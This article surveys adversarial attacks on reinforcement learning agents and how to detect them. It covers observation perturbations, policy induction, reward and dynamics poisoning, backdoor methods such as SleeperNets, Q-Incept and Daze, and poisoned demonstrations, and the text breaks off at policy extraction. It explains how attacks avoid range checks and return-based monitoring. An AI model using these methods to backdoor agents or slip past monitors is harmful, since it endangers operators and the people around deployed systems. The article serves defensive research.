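# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning policies, and Wasserstein robust training as a defence

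## Reinforcement learning agents and the ways they can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a numerical reward that measures how good the result was. Researchers have trained agents to play video games and Go, move robot arms, and drive. An adversarial attack deliberately interferes with an agent to make it fail or behave as the attacker wishes. The attacker may alter the images or sensor readings that reach the agent, corrupt the experience from which it learns, or play against it in a way that exposes its weaknesses.

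Most defences train the agent to handle the worst conditions it might meet. In Wasserstein robust training, those conditions are changes in the environment, and the agent trains against the most damaging environment within a set Wasserstein distance of the simulator. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Almost all the evidence on attacks and defences comes from simulators and published benchmarks.

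### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent chooses action a in state s. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy.

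The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Published test scores are often the undiscounted sum, so two papers that report "returns" may not be reporting the same quantity. The clean return is the return the agent earns when nobody attacks it.

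Many algorithms work through the Q-function. Q\*(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q\*(s′,a′) ]

An agent that knew Q\* would only have to pick the action with the largest value. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, to estimate these values from the screens of Atari games. Its input is the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey-scale pixels, and it has one output per available action. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's estimate for the action taken and a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), computed with an older copy of the weights. The algorithm also stores past transitions in a replay memory and learns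 from random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too alike to be useful training data on their own. Since the target depends on the network's estimate at the next observation, anyone who can alter that observation can influence what the network learns.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which clips the objective to remove the incentive to move the policy far from the previous one in a single update.

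### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a network give the wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this weakness to neural networks being nearly linear. For a linear score w·x, adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score by w·η. If each coordinate can move by at most ε, the largest increase comes from moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight.

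Suppose a vehicle's policy reads x₁, how close the nearest obstacle is, and x₂, how clear the lane is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It brakes when g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ is positive and drives on otherwise. At the observation (0.50, 0.70), the score is 1.50 − 1.40 = 0.10, and the vehicle brakes. An attacker who can change each reading by up to ε = 0.03 lowers the score by subtracting 0.03 from x₁ and adding 0.03 to x₂. The policy now receives (0.47, 0.73), the score is 1.41 − 1.46 = −0.05, and the vehicle drives on. The attack lowers the score by ε × (3 + 2) = 0.15, so any ε above 0.02 would have been enough to change the action. Of the four ways to change both readings by 0.03, only this one makes the vehicle drive on.

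Attacks become much more effective as the number of inputs grows. A DQN reads 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Suppose a linear score over these inputs has weights that are all close to m in magnitude. A well-aimed change of 0.001 per pixel then moves the score by about 28m, which is 168 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size, about 0.17m, because random changes mostly cancel. Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness, no matter how much of it the tester applies.

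Real networks are not linear, but the same step works on a local linear approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ,x,y))

where J is a loss that grows as the network's output departs from the right answer y, θ stands for the weights, and the gradient is taken with respect to the input. A policy has no right answer to refer to. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, got round this by assuming that the policy is good at its task, so that the action it rates highest counts as correct. For a DQN they first had to turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function, since a rule that simply takes the largest value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. In the braking example the loss gradient points along −w, its sign is (−1, +1), and FGSM gives exactly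 the perturbation worked out above.

On a curved function one large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ,xᵗ,y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π, the projection, clips every coordinate back to within ε of the original input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. FGSM, by contrast, underestimates worst-case vulnerability (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026), so a claim of robustness based on FGSM alone deserves little weight.

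Even PGD may not find the most harmful perturbations when it attacks a policy. The experiments behind the conjecture used image classifiers, which handle each input separately. A policy makes hundreds of linked decisions, so the perturbation that causes the largest error at one step may not do the most harm over the episode. In Pong, for example, a wrong move while the ball is far from the paddle loses no points.

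Huang and colleagues were the first to show that adversarial examples work on trained policies at test time. They trained agents on four Atari games with DQN and two policy-gradient methods, then perturbed every frame with FGSM. In many cases, a perturbation of ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were the most fragile. A change that small disappears when the image is converted back to ordinary 8-bit encoding, so the result is stronger evidence that the networks were sensitive than that someone could deliver the attack through a normal image file. Later attacks need less knowledge of the victim and are designed for goals other than lowering the score.

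The same experiments showed that perturbations can transfer between policies, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network also works on another. The network that the attacker computes on, usually the attacker's own model of the victim, is called the surrogate. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on policies trained from different random initial weights, and then on policies trained with a different algorithm. The perturbations did less damage when the surrogate was less like the victim, but the damage was still significant for most games, so keeping a policy's weights secret protects it only partially.

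### Stating a threat model

A claim that an agent is robust means little unless it specifies when the attacker acts, through which channel, with what access to the agent, for what aim, and within what budget.

An attacker can target an agent while it is learning or after it has been trained. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) considers an attacker who alters game frames while a DQN is still learning, so that the network learns a policy of the attacker's choosing. This changes the network's weights, so the effect persists after the attacker stops altering frames. An attack at deployment does not change the weights, and the agent behaves normally again once its inputs are clean.

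The channel is the point at which the attacker touches the loop between agent and environment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, sort attacks by whether they perturb states, actions, rewards or the model. For testing a single agent, four channels matter most:

- An observation attack changes what the victim observes and leaves the true state of the environment as it was.
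- A reward attack changes the scores from which the agent learns. It can only work during training, because a policy with frozen weights no longer uses the reward.
- A dynamics perturbation changes how the environment moves from one state to the next, for example through a heavier load or a more slippery floor.
- An opponent attacks through its own legal actions, which change the true state and, through it, what the victim observes.

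Mixing up these channels leads people to think an agent is safer than it is. The literature uses "robust reinforcement learning" for robustness both to altered observations and to altered dynamics, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two. A filter that restores tampered sensor readings doesn't help when the floor really is slippery or an opponent really is standing in an odd place, because the readings are already accurate.

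The labels for an attacker's access are the most misleading because papers define them differently. A white-box attacker knows the victim's network and can compute gradients through it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) calls an attacker black-box if it sees the victim's inputs and actions, and no-box if it sees only the inputs. Huang and colleagues used "black-box" for an attacker who does not know the victim's weights but can train its own policies in the training simulator. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and no trial queries to the victim. The recordings can come from a different agent doing the same task, but like Huang's attacker,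 this one needs a matching environment to train in.

Fan and colleagues also list whether each attack needs the victim's gradients, its value estimates, queries to it, a safety specification, demonstrations or a task environment. Testers should ask for this list, since it is more useful than the labels. For example, the Behaviour Imitation Attack of Yamabe and colleagues, which trains an adversary to make the victim reproduce demonstrated behaviour, counts as querying the victim even in its no-box form, because the victim has to run while the adversary trains.

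Attack budgets are measured in several ways. The most common measure is ε, the largest change allowed to any one coordinate of an observation, and its meaning depends on the units. Yamabe and colleagues allow 0.3 standard deviations on standardised inputs, while Fan and colleagues allow between 0.003 and 0.007 in the raw sensor coordinates of a driving simulator, so the numbers can't be compared directly. A budget may also limit how many time steps the attacker perturbs. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) perturbed the frame only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. In five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame, while perturbing only a quarter as many frames. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) study an attacker that first trains a copy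 of the victim, and they penalise the attacker one unit for every step it perturbs.

### The standard model of an observation attack

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), the model that most later work on observation attacks uses. It adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary ν, which replaces the true state s with a false observation from a set B(s), typically everything within ε of s. In the paper's example, a car that navigates by satellite positioning receives a slightly wrong position, plans a route that would be sensible from that position, and hits a wall.

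For a fixed policy π and a fixed adversary ν, the expected discounted return V from state s obeys

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

The false observation ν(s) appears only in the policy. The transition probabilities and rewards still depend on the true state s. In an attack on the dynamics, the agent acts on the true state and the adversary chooses the transition probabilities p.

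If the adversary chooses false observations at random, with probability ν(ŝ|s) of showing ŝ in state s, then victim and adversary together behave like a single policy, the composite policy:

π∘ν(a|s) = Σ ν(ŝ|s) π(a|ŝ), summed over the false observations ŝ

Suppose a vehicle brakes with probability 0.9 when it observes an obstacle and 0.2 when it observes an open road. If there is an obstacle and an adversary shows the vehicle an open road half the time, the composite policy brakes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. By the same formula, the adversary can only produce mixtures of the victim's action distributions at observations in B(s). If the victim never reverses at any of those observations, no observation attack can make it reverse in state s.

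Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst adversary against a fixed policy is well defined and that one can compute its effect by repeatedly applying an equation like the one above, with a minimum over B(s). Finding the best policy is harder. They built a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an attack receives no reward under attack, while a random policy still receives some, so ranking policies by clean return can give the reverse of their order under attack. They also showed that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every state at once, so anyone claiming that a policy is optimally robust has to specify the starting states. The theory assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state. It does not cover an adversary that limits its number of attacks per episode, because that adversary must keep track of how many it has used.

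### Four aims, and what the return shows of them

A delivery vehicle might earn a point for each parcel it delivers on time and lose a little for each minute on the road. Its operator might count safety violations separately, as a cost of one unit for every second above the speed limit. An attacker could tamper with the vehicle's sensor readings.

An attacker that wants to lower the return makes the vehicle miss turnings so that the parcels arrive late. This is called a reward-minimising attack, and much of the early literature studied only this kind. The operator will notice a successful attack because it lowers the return, which the operator monitors.

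The attacker may instead want the vehicle to end up in a particular yard, by any route. Lin and colleagues use the term "enchanting attack" for luring an agent to a chosen state. Their attack predicts future frames with a learned video model, plans a sequence of actions that leads to the chosen state, and perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first of those actions. It then plans again. The attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. It lowers the return if the yard is across town, because the day's deliveries suffer, but hardly affects it if the yard is on the way.

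Imposing a behaviour is more ambitious, because it concerns everything the vehicle does along the way. Yamabe and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a delivery car slow down at a crossing to cause congestion, or drive towards a shop that profits from the visit. If the timetable has some slack, every parcel still arrives on time, so they conclude that an attacker can steer a victim without reducing its return. This conclusion rests more on argument than on measurement, because in their main experiments the imposed task is the opposite of the trained one. For example, an agent trained to close a window is made to open it, and so fails at its trained task.

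Researchers have measured the safety violations that attacks cause. An attacker who makes a delivery vehicle speed may well improve its deliveries. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. Safe reinforcement learning maximises return subject to a limit on expected safety cost, so any policy with a higher return than the best policy within the limit must break the limit. An attacker who pushes the return above that optimum therefore causes violations, even without aiming to.

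Liu and colleagues attacked a simulated car that earns reward for running fast between two boundaries. Without an attack, the car scored 561 with a safety cost of 0.16. When an attack chose its observations to maximise estimated reward, it scored 625 with a safety cost of 184. A standard attack, which pushes the agent's actions as far as possible from their normal values, was effective at lowering the reward but mostly failed to cause safety violations, perhaps because an agent that performs badly also stays away from the dangerous regions. Testing an agent only against reward-minimising attacks may therefore fail to show whether an attack could make it unsafe.

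Reward-maximising attacks do not always stay hidden. On a drone that had to fly in circles, the same attack raised the cost from about 5 to 20 but cut the score from 707 to 122, a drop any operator would have noticed. Fan and colleagues report an intermediate case, in which a simulated drone's return under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the attack budget grew, still below the clean 1,137, while its safety cost rose from 9 to 256. A monitor tracking return would have raised an alarm but rated the worst attack as the mildest. In their driving simulator, the return stayed between 247 and 256, close to the clean 256.5, while the number of steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode. That is a small share of an episode that can last 1,001 steps, but the clean policy almost never sped.

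A tester can therefore reliably detect reward-minimising attacks from a fall in return, but can detect attacks with other aims this way only when they happen to interfere with the task. To detect the rest, the tester also has to record safety cost, the states in which episodes end, and how far the actions differ from those of the unattacked agent. Total cost can be misleading too. On another drone task, Fan and colleagues found that larger attack budgets made the drone fly worse and raised the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264, but total cost fell because the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent.

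The table below answers the five questions for the main attacks on policies. The worst-case dynamics in the last row need no human attacker; they are the hypothetical adversary used in Wasserstein training.

| Attack | When | Channel | Access | Aim | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy induction | Training | Observation | Input format, reward function and rough update timing; no weights or architecture | Victim learns the target policy | ε per observation |
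| Attack through a copy | Deployment | Observation | Victim's observations, actions and rewards; a replica of the environment | Lower return | A charge for each perturbed step |
| Behaviour Imitation Attack | Deployment | Observation | Black-box or no-box, with the victim running; demonstrations of the target behaviour | Victim follows the target policy | ε per coordinate, at every step |
| Adversarial opponent | Deployment | Opponent's actions | Repeated play against the victim | Victim loses | Whatever moves the game allows |
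| Worst-case dynamics | Deployment, rehearsed in training | Dynamics | The policy under training | Lower return | Radius ρ around the simulator |

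## Attacking during training: inducing a policy the attacker has chosen

In Behzadan and Munir's policy induction attack, the attacker alters the game frames that a DQN receives during training. The aim is to make the DQN learn a behaviour the attacker has chosen, called the target policy.

### How policy induction works

The attacker can change the pixels that the victim receives but not the score. It has to guess the victim's architecture, but a network that takes images as input is probably convolutional. It also has to alter each frame before the victim processes it, which requires either predicting the frame or delaying its delivery.

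The attacker makes two preparations. It trains a DQN of its own on a reward function that pays for the behaviour it wants, which gives it the target policy. It then sets up a replica of the victim, a second DQN with random weights that will learn alongside the victim from the same experience. (Copying an agent that has finished training is a separate technique.) Once the victim starts training, the attacker repeats five steps:

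1. It observes the victim's state, action and reward, and the next state before the victim receives it.
2. It looks up the action that the target policy would take in that next state.
3. It computes, on the replica, a small perturbation that gives this action the highest value.
4. It updates the replica using the perturbed state.
5. It passes the perturbed state to the victim, which learns from it and chooses its next action from it.

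The perturbation affects the weights because the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), contains the network's own estimate at the next observation. Suppose a step in Pong brings no reward and γ is 0.99. At the clean next frame, the network estimates the value of "up" at 0.6 and "down" at 0.2, so the target is 0.594. The attacker perturbs the frame so that the estimate for "down" rises to 0.9. The target becomes 0.891, and training pushes the estimate for the previous action towards a value 0.297 too high. Later targets for the step before that use the inflated estimate, so the error moves backwards through the game, shrinking by only 1 per cent per step as long as the inflated action has the highest value.

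This explains how the attack corrupts learning better than how it would install a particular policy. The maximum passes on the value 0.891 but not the action it belonged to. The victim moves down in response to the perturbed frame and stores that experience, but the score that follows is genuine. If moving down loses the point, the network learns from a reward of −1 and lowers its estimate of that action's value. The attacker has to keep perturbing frames faster than genuine rewards correct the damage.

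The printed algorithm also appears to add the perturbation twice, first to the next state and again when computing the replica's target, so the replica would learn from a state perturbed twice as much as the one the victim receives. The line that computes the target also omits γ. Both are probably typing errors. A tester who reproduces the attack should add the perturbation only once, since a replica that learns from different inputs than the victim is likely to be a worse surrogate.

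### What the Pong experiments measured

Behzadan and Munir trained a DQN to play Pong against a simple scripted opponent. The DQN needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51 per cent of the time.

They first checked whether an attacker could make the network choose a particular action. At regular intervals during training, they drew 100 observations from its replay memory and tried to induce a random action other than the best one. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which finds the pixels with the most influence on the desired output and changes only those. JSMA succeeded every time. FGSM's success rate fell by about one per cent for every 100,000 observations of further training. The two rates are hard to compare, because FGSM changes every pixel slightly while JSMA changes a few pixels a lot.

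They then trained a second network with a similar architecture on the same replay memory. More than 70 per cent of the perturbations also affected this network. The test made transfer easier than in a real attack, where the attacker would have to guess the architecture. Affecting the second network is also a weaker requirement than making it choose the attacker's action.

The final experiment tested the whole attack, using JSMA. The attacker's reward was the negative of the game score, so its target policy was to lose as many points as possible. The victim's reward quickly fell below that of an unattacked DQN, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

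This shows that the attack ruins training, but not that the victim learned the attacker's policy. Losing was the goal and reward was the only measurement, so the experiment can't distinguish a victim that learned to lose from one that learned nothing useful. The victim may even have learned to play reasonably well but misread perturbed frames. A better test would use a target behaviour unrelated to the score, such as keeping the paddle in the upper half of the screen. After training, the tester would freeze the weights and count how often the victim's actions match the target policy's on clean frames. Repeating the test with untargeted perturbations would show how much of that agreement comes from disrupted training alone.

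### Can the victim recover?

Behzadan and Munir doubted that the defences of the time would stop the attack. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs, forces the attacker to use larger perturbations. But nobody can train on every perturbation, and the retrained network has new adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first, had already failed against stronger attacks on image classifiers. Behzadan and Munir suggested making the agent explore more when its performance drops, and filtering out regular perturbations before the network learns from them, but tested neither idea.

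In their next paper, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) found that DQNs can sometimes recover from attacks during training. They trained DQNs on Breakout and Pong and perturbed each frame with a fixed probability, because an attacker may not manage to perturb every frame. At probabilities of 20 and 40 per cent, the score fell and then recovered. At 80 and 100 per cent, the agents did not recover within the experiment. Behzadan and Munir suggest that, because a DQN learns from random samples of its replay memory, it can adapt only once the memory holds enough perturbed experience.

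The agents that recovered played almost as well on clean frames as agents that had never been attacked. They also did better than normally trained agents when FGSM perturbed every frame at test time. The agents attacked at 80 and 100 per cent played badly even on clean frames, so the attack had damaged their weights and they were not just misreading perturbed inputs.

These results don't show that a DQN would recover from policy induction. The perturbations were untargeted, so they pushed the agent away from its best action without favouring any particular alternative. They also began only when the agent had nearly finished learning. An attacker who starts earlier and always pushes towards the same policy might do lasting damage with fewer frames. The evidence for improved robustness is also limited, because the test used FGSM at the same small budget as in training, 0.004.

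### Policy teaching: changing the rewards or the dynamics

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) formalises the attacker's problem. The attacker changes the rewards or the transition probabilities, but not the observations. It knows the whole MDP but not the victim's learning algorithm. The victim maximises g(π), the long-run average reward per step under policy π.

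The attacker chooses a target policy π† and a margin Δ, and looks for the reward function R̂ closest to the true one, R:

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to g(π†) ≥ g(π) + Δ for every other policy π, with g computed under R̂

We can measure the size of the change, ‖R̂ − R‖, by the largest single change, the sum of all changes, or another norm of the same family. With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 policies other than π†, too many to check. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the 100 policies that differ from π† in a single state. This turns the problem into a convex program that a standard solver can solve in under a second.

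The cost depends on how much worse the target policy is to begin with. Let π′ be the policy that takes action a in state s and follows π† everywhere else, and let μ(s) be the share of time that π′ spends in s. For every action a other than the target one, define

χ(s,a) = max( 0, [ g(π′) − g(π†) + Δ ] / μ(s) )

and set χ to zero for target actions. The reward problem always has a solution, and its cost satisfies

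(α/2) · max χ ≤ ‖R̂ − R‖ ≤ ‖χ‖

where α, between 0 and 1, is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs.

For example, suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards 1.0 and 0.6, and the attacker wants the second action to be better by 0.1. The agent is always in the same state, so μ = 1 and χ = 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. Both actions lead to the same state, so α = 1. The bounds are therefore 0.25 and 0.5. If an attack is measured by its largest change to any one reward, the smallest successful attack lowers the first reward by 0.25, to 0.75, and raises the second by 0.25, to 0.85. Smaller changes would not be enough, because the difference between the rewards has to shift by 0.5.

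Changing both rewards is a poor strategy against an agent that is still learning, because the attacker must keep adding 0.25 at every step even after the agent has adopted the target policy. Leaving the second reward at 0.6 and lowering the first to 0.5 requires less total change in the long run. If the agent takes the first action in 300 of 10,000 steps, the changes add up to 0.5 × 300 = 150, compared with 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,500 for changing both rewards.

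The guarantee covers any learner whose regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Such a learner departs from the target policy on a shrinking share of steps, and the average size of the attacker's changes to the environment falls towards zero. A better learning algorithm therefore does not protect against the attack, because it finds the best policy in the poisoned environment sooner. In a four-state simulation, Rakhsha and colleagues counted how often the learner's actions differed from the target policy's, which the Pong experiment did not measure. The learner came to follow the target policy even though the attacker did not use knowledge of the learner's algorithm.

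Changing the dynamics is harder and sometimes impossible. If every action in every state pays the same, no change to the transitions makes one policy better than another. In the one-state example, there is nowhere else to send the agent. A dynamics attack is certain to exist if every pair (s,a) with χ(s,a) > 0 satisfies

β(s,a) ≥ Δ(1 + D)

where

β(s,a) = R(s,π†(s)) − R(s,a) + B(s) − V_min − δ(V_max − V_min)

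V(s) is how much more or less reward π† collects when it starts in s than its long-run average would suggest, and V_min and V_max are its smallest and largest values. B(s) is the expected V of the next state under π†, and D is the longest expected travel time between two states under π†. The constant δ limits the attack by requiring every transition probability to stay at or above δ times its original value. The condition requires the target action to lead to states that are, on average, sufficiently better than the worst one. The attacker can then make competing actions lead to the worst state more often.

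When the condition holds, an attack exists with cost at most 2‖Λ‖. Here Λ = (χ₀ + Δ(1 + D)) / (χ₀ + β) for the pairs that need changing and zero for the rest, and χ₀ is χ computed with Δ = 0. Any dynamics attack has cost at least δα · max χ₀ / (2 max|V|). In the four-state simulation, dynamics attacks became impossible at margins above 0.85, while reward attacks worked at every margin up to 1.

### Environments that resist reward poisoning

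Reward poisoning always works in this theory because the attacker can set the reward for each state and action separately, without limit. Many agents generalise, so changing one reward affects their estimates of others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs, in which each reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action.

Suppose there is one state and one feature, which equals 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the other. With a weight of 0.8, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. To keep long-run costs low, the attacker must leave the target action's reward at 0.4, but this fixes the weight at 0.8, so a linear learner still values the other action at 0.8. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that a convex program can determine whether an attack is possible in the general case. It computes the largest margin by which the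 attacker can make the target policy better than the alternatives without changing the rewards the target policy receives. If the margin is positive, the attack succeeds and its cost per episode shrinks to zero. If not, the environment is robust against that target policy, even when the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm.

They tested the program on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, with 100 environments for each prediction. Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of the environments that the program classed as vulnerable and failed in 88 to 95 per cent of those it classed as robust. This accuracy is good, but the predictions apply to the learned approximation, and they differed between training runs on the same task. Each prediction also covers only one target policy, so a tester would have to run the program again for each dangerous behaviour.

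### Backdoors

A backdoor makes the victim take an action the attacker has chosen when a trigger, such as a small pattern in a corner of the image, appears in its observation. Otherwise, the victim behaves normally. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is how often the victim takes the chosen action when the trigger is present, and the clean return, which is the victim's return when the trigger is absent.

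Early backdoors inserted the trigger into some training observations and paid a fixed bonus for the chosen action and a fixed penalty for any other. This fails when the chosen action has bad enough consequences. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, solved the problem by cancelling the consequences. Their attacker waits until an episode is over and picks a few steps from the record. It adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the reward with

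1 − γV(s′) if the agent took the chosen action, and −γV(s′) otherwise

where V(s′) is the value of the next state, which the attacker estimates from the rest of the episode. The subtraction cancels everything that happens later, so the value of a state with the trigger is simply the probability of taking the chosen action. The attacker also adjusts the reward one step earlier so that the values of ordinary states don't change. In theory, the best policy in the poisoned environment always obeys the trigger and is otherwise the best policy for the original task.

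In six simulated environments, including driving, stock trading and Atari games, SleeperNets reached a 100 per cent success rate, and average clean return was at least 96.5 per cent of normal. By poisoning only when the success rate dropped below 100 per cent, the attacker could alter as little as 0.001 per cent of observations in Breakout. However, the attacker needs access to the machine that trains the agent.

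The weakness of SleeperNets is that its altered rewards can be very large. Suppose one action ends the episode with no reward and another leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.99, the second action is worth 99, so the attacker needs a reward above 99 to make the first look better. The real rewards here are all between 0 and 1, so a range check would detect the altered reward, and clipping rewards to that range would defeat the attack. When rewards were confined to their natural range, SleeperNets' success rate fell to 56 per cent in Q\*bert and zero in Frogger, but stayed at 100 per cent in Breakout.

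*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), which reports these tests, also presents an attack that avoids detection by the range check. The attack, Q-Incept, finds steps where the agent's action worked well. It adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the one the attacker has chosen, so the agent learns that the chosen action led to the good outcome. All rewards stay within the natural range. Q-Incept reached 100 per cent success in five of seven environments, 93 per cent in a network-defence task and 62 per cent in a motorway-merging task.

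More recent backdoors require less access. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider a developer who releases a malicious simulator and can neither see nor change the rewards. Their attack, Daze, occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action, training continues normally. If it doesn't, the simulator executes random actions for the next few steps. This usually lowers the return, so the agent learns to take the chosen action when it sees the trigger.

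Daze succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time in three simulated robot tasks with triggers at 1 per cent of steps, and return without the trigger stayed close to normal. The trigger in those tasks was an extra number added to the observation, which is easier to learn than a realistic trigger. But Daze also worked with camera images, and the poisoned policies transferred to real robots. A wheeled robot normally crossed an intersection and avoided another vehicle, but accelerated and crashed when the trigger appeared. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes another attack on a real robot, which uses printed triggers and concentrates the poisoning on the moments when the choice of action matters most.

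### Poisoned demonstrations

Some agents learn without rewards, by imitating recorded demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation. An attacker who can edit the recordings can add a backdoor without changing any of the recorded actions.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, did this in a car-racing game. They added a red square of 3 × 3 pixels to the corner of 5 per cent of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31 per cent of all the data. The square then made the trained policy accelerate about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a policy trained on clean data. Without the square, the poisoned policy scored 839 on average and the clean one 841.

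The damage depends heavily on when the trigger appears. Kalra and colleagues allowed the attacker 100 triggers. Using them at random moments reduced the average score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road does little harm. The average fell to −4,732 when they saved the triggers for moments when the policy was nearly certain of an action other than accelerating, such as turning in a sharp bend, although results varied a lot between runs. A tester who tries a suspected trigger only at random moments could easily conclude that it is harmless.

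### How to detect an attack on training

The chance of success depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker that can only perturb frames has to keep perturbing them, because the genuine rewards correct the network. An attacker that controls the rewards only has to change them when the agent departs from the target policy, unless the agent generalises in a way that blocks the attack. A backdoor works best when its trigger almost never occurs naturally in training, because ordinary experience with the trigger would contradict what the attacker is teaching the agent.

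A normal training curve rules out crude damage but is almost no help in detecting backdoors. To find a backdoor, the tester needs to compare the training data with a second record made where the attacker has no access. Experiments support the range check for SleeperNets, but the other checks in the table are inferred from how each attack works.

| Attack | What the training data show | Check |
|---|---|---|
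| Perturbed frames | Return collapses, or dips and recovers | Compare stored frames with the originals; test the frozen policy on clean frames |
| Poisoned rewards | Wrong rewards, mostly for non-target actions and rarer as training goes on | Recompute rewards from the true states and actions |
| Poisoned dynamics | Correct rewards, but some actions lead to bad states too often | Compare transition frequencies with a trusted simulator |
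| SleeperNets | Normal return; a few extreme rewards | Check that rewards are in range, and clip them |
| Q-Incept | Normal return and reward range; some stored actions never happened | Compare stored actions with those the environment executed |
| Daze | Normal return; short runs of random behaviour after a trigger | Read the simulator's code; replay the actions in another simulator |
| Poisoned demonstrations | Correct actions; one visual pattern keeps occurring with the same action | Compare with the original recordings; look for small image regions that predict an action |

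A range check can miss policy teaching. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, the attacker lowered the first reward to 0.5, which looks ordinary. Recomputing the reward would reveal the change, but it does not help against Daze, because the simulator's rewards are correct for what really happened. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, but warn that the attack resembles domain randomisation, the common practice of randomly varying a simulator to make policies more robust.

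Other defences look for the trigger after training. They usually need clean data for comparison, which a user of a malicious simulator does not have. Rathbun and colleagues also showed that attackers can design triggers to evade these defences. *Plan2Cleanse*, a defence published in 2026, instead uses planning at test time to deal with backdoors. It cites an earlier attack that edits the weights of a finished policy and needs no training data. Checking the training data cannot catch this attack, so the user should also verify that the deployed weights are identical to those training produced.

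## Copying a trained policy and attacking through the copy

An attacker who cannot interfere with training or read the trained weights may still be able to watch which action the agent chooses in each situation. With enough of these examples, the attacker can train a network to make the same choices and use it to plan attacks on the original agent. Researchers call the copying step policy extraction.

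### How imitation learning becomes policy extraction

Imitation learning began as a way for machines to learn skills from human demonstrations. The same methods can also copy a trained agent without its owner's consent.

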